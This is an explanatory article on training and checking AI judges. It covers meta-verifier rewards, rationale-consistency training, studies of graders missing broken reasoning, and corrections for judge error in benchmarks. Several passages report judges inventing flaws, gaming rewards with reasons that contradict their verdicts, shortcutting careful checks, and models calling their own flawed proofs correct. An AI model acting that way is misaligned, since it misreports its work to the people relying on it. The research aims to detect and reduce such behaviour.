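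3. Mathematicians graded the judge's assessments 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the listed problems were real and justified the score.
4. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the assessment, but has no expert's notes on the proof.
5. They trained the judge further, with the meta-verifier's grade as part of the reward.

The judge's new reward was

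reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the assessment has the required format and 0 if it doesn't, s′ is the judge's score, s is the mathematicians' score, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the parts multiply, a correct score can't make up for an assessment that contains only invented flaws.

The meta-verifier gives 0 if every listed flaw is false and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if all are real, unless the assessment misdescribes something or gives a score that doesn't fit the flaws. Its instructions are to disregard praise and to accept a claim that the proof has no errors, even when the proof has obvious ones.

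Suppose that mathematicians give the seven-step proof 0.5, because it is mostly right but omits a detail. The rewards would be:

| Judge's score | Flaws listed | Reward without the meta-verifier | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The gap in step 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | The gap in step 7 and the division in step 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | The division in step 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

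The last two rows show a side effect of the new reward. A judge that detects something wrong but can't locate it earns more by calling the proof perfect than by giving the right score with a false reason. If the proof is worthless (a true score of 0), both choices earn nothing. The new reward discourages false complaints, but in some cases it may also discourage correct suspicions.

On proofs kept out of training, the average grade of the judge's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the judge had been trained to raise them, so some of the rise may come from learning what the meta-verifier grades highly. Grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence that the assessments improved.

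Once the meta-verifier worked, the researchers also used it to label new proofs:

1. The judge assesses a proof several times independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each assessment that reports a problem, again several times. The assessment counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The procedure looks at the assessments with the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
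4. If no assessment reports a valid problem, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This relies on the fact that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If a single assessment has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 16 independent assessments finds it is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97 percent

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if the judge always misses a flaw in a proof, the proof gets a perfect score, which trains the next version of the judge to miss the same flaw.

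The researchers used a similar reward to make a model assess its own proofs. They had found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The proof's quality counted for 76 percent of the new reward and the self-assessment for 24 percent. A model that submits a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

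*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends this kind of training to judges of images. The judge has to give a reason only when it rejects an image. The reason can be a written explanation or a box around the faulty area, and a meta-verifier grades it.

### Rewarding the points a human critic made

Wang and colleagues, who measured rationale consistency in 19 models, also trained judges to improve it. They multiplied a reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, which the judge listed in order of importance:

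reward for reasons = (1/n) × (sum of P_k over each position k where the judge's reason matches a human point)

where n is the number of points the human critic made and P_k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match one of them.

The critic of the advertisements for Tips made four points. A judge that gives three of them as its first three reasons earns (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If it first praises the emoji and the heading and then gives the same three points, it earns

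(1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 ≈ 0.36

False reasons at the end of the list don't lower the reward, because the sum includes only positions with a match. This reward mainly encourages a judge to find the important points, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier discourages it from inventing flaws.

The researchers trained one version on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons together.

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on both |
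|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, mixed tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Its verdicts earned nearly the same reward as those of the version trained on both verdicts and reasons, but it increasingly wrote things like "Response B is more detailed" instead of pointing to a specific mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that it stopped doing laborious checks because simpler cues earned almost as much reward. The improvement from training on both was much smaller for creative writing, which came from different annotators, so better reasons on one kind of work may not carry over fully to another.

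Training on reasons alone also failed. The judge learned to write reasons that earned a high reward but gave verdicts that contradicted them, because training didn't reward correct verdicts.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a stricter reward, given only when a judge's verdict was right and its reasons agreed with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a 14-billion-parameter judge gave wrong reasons for 40.0 percent of its right verdicts before training, 46.9 percent after training on verdicts alone, and 29.2 percent after training on both verdicts and reasons. For an eight-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 45.8, 44.6 and 34.6 percent, so training on verdicts alone doesn't always make the reasons worse.

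Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges' reasons in these tests, so the trained judges may partly have learned to explain things the way Gemini does.

### Do better reasons bring better verdicts?

DeepSeek's judge gave better reasons without becoming more accurate, but Wang and colleagues' judges improved in both respects. Later experiments also had mixed results. The table compares training on verdicts alone with training on verdicts and reasons. Lai and colleagues' figures are averages over three tests.

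| Study and judge | Measure | Trained on verdicts | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Three tests | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3 14B | Three tests | 76.4% | 78.0% |
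| Kong and colleagues, Intern-S2 35B | Invalid proofs rejected | 67.3% | 72.1% |
| | Valid proofs accepted | 65.5% | 66.1% |

Kong and colleagues trained their judge on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs. The meta-verifier compared each assessment with the experts' notes, so missing a fatal error lowered the judge's reward. Their 4.8-point gain in rejecting invalid proofs is less certain than it looks, because the test had only 94 proofs and the gain amounts to at most four or five of them.

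The choice of training examples made a bigger difference. After the researchers added more difficult proofs, most of them flawed, the judge accepted only 56.8 percent of valid proofs. They then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions, and the figure rose to 81.4 percent.

The difference between DeepSeek's result and Wang and colleagues' may come from what each reward gives credit for. A judge can score well with DeepSeek's meta-verifier by deleting false complaints, which improves the text without helping the judge find anything new. Wang and colleagues' reward gives credit for matching a human critic's points, so the judge has to find them, and finding that an advertisement exceeds the character limit helps it choose the right one. Kong and colleagues' reward also gives credit for finding the real error, so their result fits this explanation, though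 only weakly.

Another possibility is that the judges simply had more information to learn from, since a human's list of four faults contains much more information than a single preference. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this. It compares two judges retrained with Wang and colleagues' method to judges trained on verdicts alone. Average accuracy over seven tests was 65.9 percent with either method for one model. For the other, it was 66.6 percent with Wang and colleagues' method and 67.4 percent with verdicts alone. But their method could use only the 12,000 examples that included human critiques, while the verdict-only judges learned from all 60,000. In this comparison, reasons for a fifth of the examples helped accuracy about as much as verdicts for the rest.

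The researchers' own method extends the human critiques to the other 48,000 examples. A helper model learns from the critiques to list the key points a judge should make about any pair of answers. It then marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. With m, u and e as the numbers of each, the score for the reasons is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a judge makes three of four key points and omits the fourth, it scores 6/7, or about 0.86. If it misstates the fourth, it scores 6/8, or 0.75. The judge gets this score as a bonus only when its verdict is right.

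The two judges trained this way averaged 69.2 and 70.3 percent on the seven tests. The researchers also trained the larger one without the bonus, keeping everything else the same. Its share of right verdicts with unreliable reasons rose from 17.1 to 25.8 percent, and its average accuracy fell by about two points. This is better evidence that rewarding reasons can improve verdicts, because both versions had the same examples. However, the gain is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found on JudgeBench.

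Better reasons can be useful even when the verdicts don't improve, because a false reason becomes a clearer warning. Take Lai and colleagues' larger judge on HelpSteer3, and suppose that its wrong verdicts always have wrong reasons. After training on verdicts, it was right 75.5 percent of the time, and 46.9 percent of its right verdicts had wrong reasons. The chance that a verdict with a wrong reason was right was therefore

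(0.755 × 0.469) / (0.755 × 0.469 + 0.245) ≈ 59 percent

After training on both, the same calculation gives about 48 percent, although the judge's overall accuracy had risen slightly to 76.3 percent.

### Sound reasons or faithful ones?

Shao and colleagues write that their meta-verifier makes the judge's reports more faithful, but it checks only whether the reported flaws are real and fit the score, which is soundness in the terms used here. The other rewards compare the judge's reasons with those of a person or another model, and none tests what caused the verdict.

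A judge could therefore earn the full reward with unfaithful reasons. For example, it could reject the seven-step proof because a label names a weak model as its author, then cite the gap in step 7. Training would reinforce the whole assessment, including the reliance on the label. If weak models wrote most of the bad proofs in the training data, relying on the label would even help the judge earn rewards.

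Training could still make reasons more faithful indirectly. DeepSeek's judge and Wang and colleagues' judges write their reasons before the verdict, so careful checking can inform the decision. A judge that has learned to count characters has less need to write a heading claiming that it counted them when it didn't. The near disappearance of one-sided praise fits this, since a judge that had already chosen would be expected to praise only the winner. But a judge can also learn to write comparisons after it has chosen.

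The closest evidence comes from judges that reasoned without special training. Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant cues to pairs of answers and measured the consistency of the largest model's verdicts. When the instructions claimed that 90 percent of people preferred one answer, consistency was 86.6 percent without reasoning and 91.8 percent with it. When a label named the supposed author of an answer, the figures were 91.2 and 93.2 percent. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the influence of these cues but didn't remove it. Tapwal and colleagues designed Proof-Before-Preference to reduce the same kind of influence.

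A direct test would swap the labels on the same work and compare how the judge's verdicts shift before and after it is trained on its reasons. If the training makes the reasons more faithful, the verdicts should shift less, or the judge should mention the labels more often when its verdicts do shift. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Training on reasons also helps less when a judge accepts a proof than when it rejects one. DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't check what a judge praises in a proof, and the one used by Kong and colleagues seldom lowered the score of a correct acceptance. Either kind of training gives a judge little incentive to explain correctly why a good proof works.

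## Whether people and other models notice wrong reasons

Readers can trust a verdict less because its reason is false only if they notice the error. People check some reasons themselves and have a second model check others, as DeepSeek did with its meta-verifier. Both people and models may struggle most when the verdict is right, because a correct conclusion can make the argument for it look better than it is.

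### Right answers with broken reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. They damaged the reasoning in one of four ways but kept the correct final answer.

Their instructions to graders include a simple problem that can illustrate all four. A class has 24 students. Half are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are catching up on homework. The correct solution is 24/2 = 12, 24/3 = 8, 12 + 8 = 20 and 24 − 20 = 4.

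| Flaw | How it would look in this problem |
|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question leaves out the number of students and what they are doing, but the solution uses these facts anyway |
| Shuffled steps | The solution starts with 24 − 20 = 4 and works out the 12 and the 8 afterward |
| Missing step | The solution goes straight from 12 and 8 to the answer, 4 |
| Circular reasoning | The answer must be 4 because only 4 keeps the class in balance |

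Nine models graded 1,001 damaged solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that the reasoning had no flaws. Any lower grade counted as noticing the damage. Claude Fable 5 noticed it in 83.4 percent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 78.9 percent, GPT-5 in 51.6 percent and the older o1 in 25.2 percent. Yet each of the nine models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. Each also gave full marks to at least 90.5 percent of the undamaged solutions and marked down at least 97.4 percent of solutions with wrong answers.

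The researchers also recruited 195 people, who solved 80.8 percent of the problems they received and noticed the damage in 74.5 percent of the damaged solutions. They did better than most of the models, but the comparison favors people because they saw only the easier, school-level problems, and the models did worse on the harder ones.

People also marked down 16.9 percent of the undamaged solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5 percent. These people were therefore about 4.4 times as likely to mark down a damaged solution as an undamaged one (74.5/16.9), and GPT-5 was at least 5.4 times as likely (51.6/9.5). So a low grade from GPT-5 is at least as good a sign of broken reasoning as one from a person, even though GPT-5 misses far more damaged solutions.

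GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4 percent of the damaged solutions, so its approval only about halves the odds that the reasoning is broken. Approval from a person cuts those odds to about a third of what they were, and approval from Claude Fable 5 cuts them to less than a fifth.

Even these figures may overstate the graders' performance. A grade of 2 counted as a success whatever the grader complained about, so some successes may be right verdicts with wrong reasons.

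### Do shuffled steps count as broken reasoning?

Every line of a shuffled solution is still true, and a reader can put the lines back in order. GPT-5.4 graded one shuffled solution that stated the total hours of television watched over four days before working out the hours for any single day. It recalculated every number, called the order "not ideal", found no real logical flaw and gave full marks. Many teachers would probably give it full marks too.

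However, the graders' instructions included a shuffled solution to the class problem and gave it a grade of 1. GPT-5.4 noticed the shuffling but didn't apply that standard, so it failed to follow instructions rather than failing to see the flaw.

Shuffling also can't explain the worst results. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 damaged solutions, but only 259 were shuffled. Even if it passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 225 of the other 742, or 30 percent. Claude Fable 5, the best model, passed only about 166 in total, so shuffled solutions could account for all of its passes.

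Sun and colleagues report exact figures by kind of flaw for three open-weight models, which only accepted or rejected each solution. The table shows how often the models rejected the damaged solutions.

| Flaw | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
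| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

These models had shorter instructions that prohibited gaps and made-up premises but didn't mention the order of the steps, so their low scores on shuffled solutions mean little.

Missing steps raise a similar doubt, because people often leave out obvious steps. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop and concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart, without writing 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but gave full marks, assuming that the student had done the subtraction "internally". The people in the study did little better than chance on this kind of flaw.

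A missing premise is the closest of the four to the wrong reasons AI judges give, because a judge that rejects a program over a requirement the task never stated is also relying on something it made up. The three models in the table failed to object to 27 to 37 percent of the solutions with made-up premises, so they would probably miss some invented requirements too.

### Does a right answer hide the flaw?

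Sun and colleagues think that models often solve the problem themselves, see that their answer matches the one they are judging, and then excuse flaws in the steps. Their first evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted by whether the model had overlooked the flaw, explained it away or penalized it. Models often explained the flaw away when the answer was right, but rarely when it was wrong. People who sorted 100 examples agreed 75 percent of the time with Haiku's labels for how the model had treated the flaw. Haiku had only summaries for models that don't show their full reasoning.

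The researchers then took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The four open-weight models they tested rejected 50 to 87 percent of these altered solutions. In another version, the researchers left the text alone and replaced the model's activations for the answer with those produced by the wrong number. This flipped 52 to 86 percent of the verdicts.

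So the final answer affects the verdict, but these tests don't prove that a right answer makes models miss the flaw. Adding 1 to the answer introduces a new mistake, and a model can reject the solution for that mistake alone. In one example, gpt-oss-20b accepted an algebra solution that cited invented axioms instead of calculating. After the change, it rejected the solution because a coefficient should have been 21, not 22. Deleting the final answer would be a better test, since the grader would have no right answer to confirm and no new error to find.

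The researchers also used probes to estimate from a model's activations whether it was treating a solution as valid. When gpt-oss-20b wrongly accepted a solution, the estimate started near 50 percent and rose above 80 percent just before the verdict. The model seems to have become more favorable to the solution as it reasoned.

Other probe results are harder to reconcile. One probe did little better than chance on the flawed solutions that gpt-oss-20b accepted. Another identified 84 percent of the shuffled solutions as flawed, although the model rejected only 22.8 percent of them. That second probe must have been right about at least

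(84.0 − 22.8) / (100 − 22.8) ≈ 79 percent

of the shuffled solutions the model accepted. Information about the shuffling was apparently present in the model's activations, but it didn't lead to a rejection.

Models trained to score each step separately have the same weakness. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8 percent of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8 percent of those with right answers and damaged reasoning. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are partly responsible. To label a step automatically, developers often have a model continue the solution from that step many times and count how often the model reaches the right answer. A capable model can recover from a faulty step, so the step can still get a high score.

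### Finding the broken step

Noticing that something is wrong is easier than locating the error. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step near the middle of each with a plausible step that didn't follow from the earlier ones. Three judges then did two tasks. In the first, they saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and named the first bad step, if there was one. The judges also did both tasks on the original solutions, which shows how often they raised false alarms.

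| Judge and task | Flagged when there was an error | Flagged when there was none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one step | 82.7% | 11.4% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, one step | 94.7% | 29.6% | 3.2 |
| o4-mini, one step | 92.0% | 10.4% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1, whole solution | 89.3% | 54.9% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, whole solution | 88.4% | 49.3% | 1.8 |
| o4-mini, whole solution | 94.2% | 40.4% | 2.3 |

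When the judges looked at a whole solution and reported an error, that was only weak evidence that it contained one. They also often named the wrong step. GPT-4.1 named the altered step in 57.6 percent of the altered solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 55.8 percent and o4-mini in 68.0 percent. Dividing by the share of altered solutions each judge flagged shows that the judges named the wrong step in between 28 and 37 percent of the ones they flagged. Many of the steps they wrongly named were close to the altered one, and on average the judges chose a step that was too early. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

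Checking every step separately wouldn't solve the problem. The typical solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini raised a false alarm on 10.4 percent of sound steps, independently each time, it would flag at least one step in

1 − 0.896¹³ ≈ 76 percent

of perfectly good solutions. The one-step question is useful when something else has already picked out the step, and a judge's complaint does exactly that. For the complaint about step 4 of the seven-step proof, a developer could show a checker the first four steps and ask whether the fourth follows.

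On problems like these, o4-mini would dismiss about 90 percent of complaints about sound steps and 8 percent of complaints about broken ones. That is slightly better than the checker assumed in the earlier calculation for GPT-5.5. The checker wouldn't need to see the complaint, so the complaint couldn't influence it the way another examiner's conclusion can influence a fingerprint expert. But the method would miss a complaint that names the right step and misdescribes the error.

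Mittal and Arike also tested how well judges notice missing steps. They deleted up to 70 percent of the steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70 percent deleted, the judges' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference score of 2.2. The reference score came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, so it is unknown how a person would have scored these solutions. Sun and colleagues likewise found that models often overlook missing steps. A checker may therefore be better at spotting a false claim in a judge's reasons than at noticing that the judge skipped a necessary check.

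### What to ask a checker

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows that checking whether a judge's reasons are correct can reveal little. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B explains the refusal by citing the assets. That is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it is refused again because of the home.

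Arunkumar had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. The rules were explicit, so a program could calculate whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the refusal. Some refusals had several independent reasons. In 37 percent of the explanations that gave at least one of these reasons completely and correctly, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal.

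Three AI judges then rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether the request would succeed if the person changed only the facts named as reasons, and how good the explanation was overall. The table gives the AUROC for each rating, which here measures how well the ratings separate explanations that offer a way to reverse the decision from those that don't (0.5 is chance).

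| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? | How good is it overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Asked whether the reasons were true, the judges gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5. Most of those ratings were probably deserved. The explanation about the family's assets, for example, is true and supports the refusal. The low AUROC mainly shows that a true reason can still be useless to the person who gets it. But the judges were also lenient. Their truth ratings barely distinguished explanations that disclosed a rule that caused the refusal from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56.

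Asking GPT-6 Luna first whether the advice would work also seems to have improved its ratings of overall quality. When it rated overall quality without considering that question first, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations.

The best question for a checker therefore depends on what the reader needs. A programmer who plans to act on a judge's complaint needs to know whether fixing that fault alone would make the program work. Asking this also reveals the problem with the complaint about step 4, since proving that x isn't zero would leave the gap in step 7. But someone who only wants to know if a rejection is justified should ask whether the alleged fault exists and would be fatal by itself. If a proof has two fatal gaps, either one justifies the rejection, even though repairing only one wouldn't save the proof.

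A better question doesn't make up for a weak checker. Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.67 when asked whether the advice would work, and Arunkumar could tell it apart from GPT-6 Luna only because the correct answers were available. Developers should test both the question and the checker on cases with known answers. When a program can carry out the proposed change, as Jin and Chen did with corrected code, running it is better than asking a model what would happen.

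### When fluent reasoning persuades the checker

A checker that reads a judge's full argument may find it convincing even when the argument is wrong. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested a similar situation. Judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning of the model that wrote it. That model, Qwen3 8B, was right only 23.2 percent of the time. The paper reports the judges' mistakes as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

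| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the reasoning made the two small judges accept nearly everything. The two stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, caught more wrong answers after reading it, but Claude also rejected almost half of the right ones. Flawed reasoning often leads to a right answer, so a judge that rejects an answer whenever it finds a bad step will also reject right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, all the judges, including the stronger two, accepted more answers after reading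 the reasoning.

To find out what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3 8B's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. In this test, GPT-4o accepted 48.6 percent of the answers with the original reasoning, 18.4 percent with the four sentences at the beginning, and 39.2 percent with them at the end. Since the added sentences were irrelevant, the judge was responding partly to how smoothly the text read. Making one of the four sentences false lowered most judges' acceptance rates a little further, but making more of them false had no consistent effect.

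The judges in this study had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to sway. Still, an invented complaint can read as smoothly as a real one, so a small model may be a poor choice for checking a larger judge's reasons. Showing the checker only the disputed step, without the judge's argument, would remove that influence.

### Whether explanations help people spot errors

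Reading an explanation doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting wrong answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 university students, all of whom had passed a screening test, on a pool of 40 AI-written answers to competition mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with one, at about three minutes each and with no paper or calculator. They were right 83.6 percent of the time without explanations and 80.9 percent with them.

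With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is only four judgments, which could easily be chance. A rough 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6. The study therefore can't show that explanations did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for readers who can work out much of the mathematics themselves.

Explanations helped much more when the reader started out weaker. Three AI models that had to decide immediately were right 55.0 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 84.8 percent when they also saw the explanation. Someone who can't solve a problem may likewise learn a lot from an explanation, but is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

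Zhu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. They add that measures to reduce this excessive trust haven't made people better at telling when to trust the AI. Neither their experiment nor Sun and colleagues' measured what people do with a verdict after they find a mistake in the reasons for it. If a judge rejects a proof over a supposed error in step 4, someone who sees that the step is correct might keep the rejection, look for another flaw or decide that the proof is fine. Deciding that the proof is fine would be an overreaction if most of the proofs are bad.

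To test explanations on a larger scale, the researchers used AI models as readers and developed a score for how well an explanation helps a reader judge an answer. They divided answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the reader had judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the average accuracy with the explanation across the groups:

score = (a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4) / 4

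where each a is the share of answers in one group that the reader judges correctly. Equal weights keep a reader from scoring well just by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. Such a reader would get 1 in two groups and 0 in the other two, for a score of 0.5.

The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mostly because readers had more trouble catching their wrong answers. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better-rated of two answers, also seemed to make its errors harder to catch. On school mathematics problems where readers had accepted a wrong answer before seeing the explanation, they corrected themselves 71.7 percent of the time with explanations from an earlier version of the model Tulu 3.1 8B, and 60.2 percent of the time after it had preference training.

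Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong explanations more fluent and so more convincing. A simpler possibility is that a better model makes fewer easy mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to spot no matter how it writes. Comparing explanations of the same wrong answers would help separate the two possibilities.

Changing the style of the explanations didn't reliably help. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in formal language or in simpler words changed mathematics scores by between −0.080 and +0.030. Making the less certain explanations sound uncertain also helped little, because the models were often no less certain when they were wrong.

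Adding new information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. A developer could do the same with an AI judge's reasons by running the judge several times and showing readers which complaints recur and which appear only once.

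## Which uses of AI judges can tolerate wrong reasons

Checking an AI judge's reasons takes time and money, and some uses don't need it. A benchmark score depends only on the judge's verdicts, and often nobody reads the reasons. But a programmer who receives a code review works directly from the reasons. Wrong reasons do more harm when someone acts on them, or when a single verdict has to be right.

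### Averages over many outputs

A benchmark usually reports the share of a model's answers that the judge accepted. Anyone who knows how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones can correct this figure without reading the judge's reasons. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes this correction with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that medical researchers use for screening tests.

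Let θ be the true share of correct answers, p the share the judge accepts, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity (the shares of correct answers it accepts and of incorrect ones it rejects). The answers it accepts are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 30 percent of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct ones, so q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9. If it accepts 66 percent of a model's answers, the true share is

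(0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60 percent

The same judge would accept 84 percent of the answers from a model that is right 90 percent of the time. It overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, so a true gap of 30 points looks like 18.

People have to label some answers to find the two error rates, and the size of this sample limits the precision of the result. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers labeled, the 95 percent interval for the 60 percent figure is about

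±1.96 × √(0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.6² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) / 0.6 ≈ ±8 points

even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other answers. With too few labels, the formula breaks down. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items were really in a catalog. For one catalog, researchers had only three labeled examples of items that weren't, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

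The same study shows why an average can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. The judge made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. Most of these canceled out, so they moved the measured rate by only 4 points. An error of that size is acceptable in a benchmark score, but the canceling doesn't help someone who needs a correct verdict on one particular item.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the labeled answers as for the rest, and wrong reasons can make that assumption false. Suppose the judge above is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it is polished. Model A is right 60 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 66 percent of its answers. Model B is right only 50 percent of the time, but its wrong answers are so polished that the judge accepts 60 percent of them instead of 30, which brings its overall acceptance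 rate to 75 percent. A developer who corrects both figures with the error rates for model A gets 60 percent for A and 75 percent for B. The correction therefore increases the less accurate model's lead from 9 points to 15.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case where a judge's error rates differed between the models it graded. The judges graded two small models' answers to biology questions. Guessing would give a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. For one judge, Mistral Large, the sum was 1.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 1.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In the same case study, applying a judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that put the wrong model ahead. Developers who compare models therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each one. Those rates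 are especially likely to differ if the judge's reasons often cite style or length.

### Screening for human review

Some judges screen large numbers of outputs and flag suspicious ones for a person to read. A wrong reason does limited harm because the person can look at the output and decide. The main drawback is the attention it takes to read the flagged outputs, which grows quickly when real problems are rare. If one output in 1,000 is bad, and the judge flags every bad output along with 1 percent of the good ones, people have to read about 11 flagged outputs to find each real problem.

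*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a much worse case at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI software for schools. Its judges look for 21 kinds of failure, such as factual errors, excessive praise, or a poor response to a student in crisis. They send flagged outputs to analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change, and don't block anything themselves. In six months, the judges recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second judge failed to confirm 94 percent of them. When a supplier upgraded the model behind one judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day, although the product had not become less accurate.

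The team ran most judges several times and flagged an output only if every run failed it. They also chose the best model for each kind of failure and rewrote many of the grading instructions so that only clear, serious failures counted. For example, the old instructions on praise let a judge fail a response for using three admiring phrases close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work. The new instructions let a judge fail it only if the praise crowds out the teaching.

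The table shows the results on 2,482 artificial test cases. Precision is the share of flags that were right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Flags to read for each one that was right | 167 | 2 |

The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written to test them. But some kinds of failure had as few as 12 examples, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5 percent.

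The improvement in precision is too large to be chance, but the exact figures are probably too favorable. The team measured precision on the same 2,482 cases it had used to adjust the judges, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Nobody labeled the cases that no judge flagged, so the number of missed failures is unknown. The experiment also didn't separate the effects of the three changes, although the team's records suggest that the new instructions helped most.

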